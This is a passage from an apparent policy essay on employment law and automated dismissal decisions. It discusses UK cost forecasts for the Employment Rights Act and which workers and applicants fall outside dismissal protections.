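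The turnover figures cover all the city's restaurants, most of which may not be subject to the law. Turnover fell from 17.2% in 2018 and 2019 to 13.5% between 2022 and 2024, while the hiring rate rose slightly, from 18.4% to 18.9%. Supporters of the law would hope for this result, but changes in the labour market after the pandemic could also explain it.

In Britain, the dispute is mainly about forecasts. According to the law firm Stone King (2026), the government expects the new six-month qualifying period to bring Acas, the public conciliation service, about 9,000 more cases a year. About 3,000 of these would become tribunal claims, and about 570 would need a judge's time. The government had estimated that protection from the first day of employment, which it later abandoned, would cost businesses about £42 million a year, or less than £7 for each of the 6.3 million employees who will now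 gain protection after six months. It expects the six-month version to cost less.

These estimates cover direct costs and largely leave out the effect of managers deciding not to take a chance on unusual candidates. The British Chambers of Commerce called the government's revised figure of £1 billion for the Employment Rights Act "likely to be a massive underestimate", according to Brightmine's *Employment Rights Act's cost impact on businesses cut by 80%*. The Chambers also doubted that anyone had enough evidence for a proper estimate, so it is hard to be sure that the figure is too low. The Department for Business and Trade expects the Act's benefits to exceed its costs if the government targets implementation well and limits unintended consequences.

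The costs also depend on how accurate an employer's decisions are. An employer whose software rarely makes mistakes, and who can show why each dismissal was justified, should pay little beyond the cost of keeping records. An employer with unreliable software would have to pay for mistakes whose costs now fall on the workers it dismisses.

### Who is left out

Employment protections serve accountability better than the other two purposes of human review. The employer can't escape responsibility for a dismissal by blaming the software or the reviewer. Protections reduce errors less directly, because the employer must expect enough successful claims to make prevention worthwhile. They guarantee a hearing only when the rules require one. An Australian platform worker can respond to a preliminary notice before losing their account, but a Californian who receives 60 days' notice of a layoff may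 never get to speak to the person who decided on it.

Employment protections don't cover many people whose livelihoods depend on automated decisions. Benefit claimants and borrowers must rely on the laws that govern benefits, credit and personal data. A genuinely self-employed translator who loses her largest client because software rated her work poorly can usually rely only on her contract. The Platform Work Directive's presumption of employment may help platform workers whom companies have wrongly classified as self-employed, but not people who really do run their own businesses.

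Job applicants can challenge discrimination, but an employer generally doesn't need a good reason to reject them. Stronger dismissal rules could make their position worse. If an employer knows that a bad recruit will be expensive to dismiss after six months, it has more reason to screen applicants strictly. If it receives 10,000 applications for one vacancy, it will probably leave much of that screening to software.
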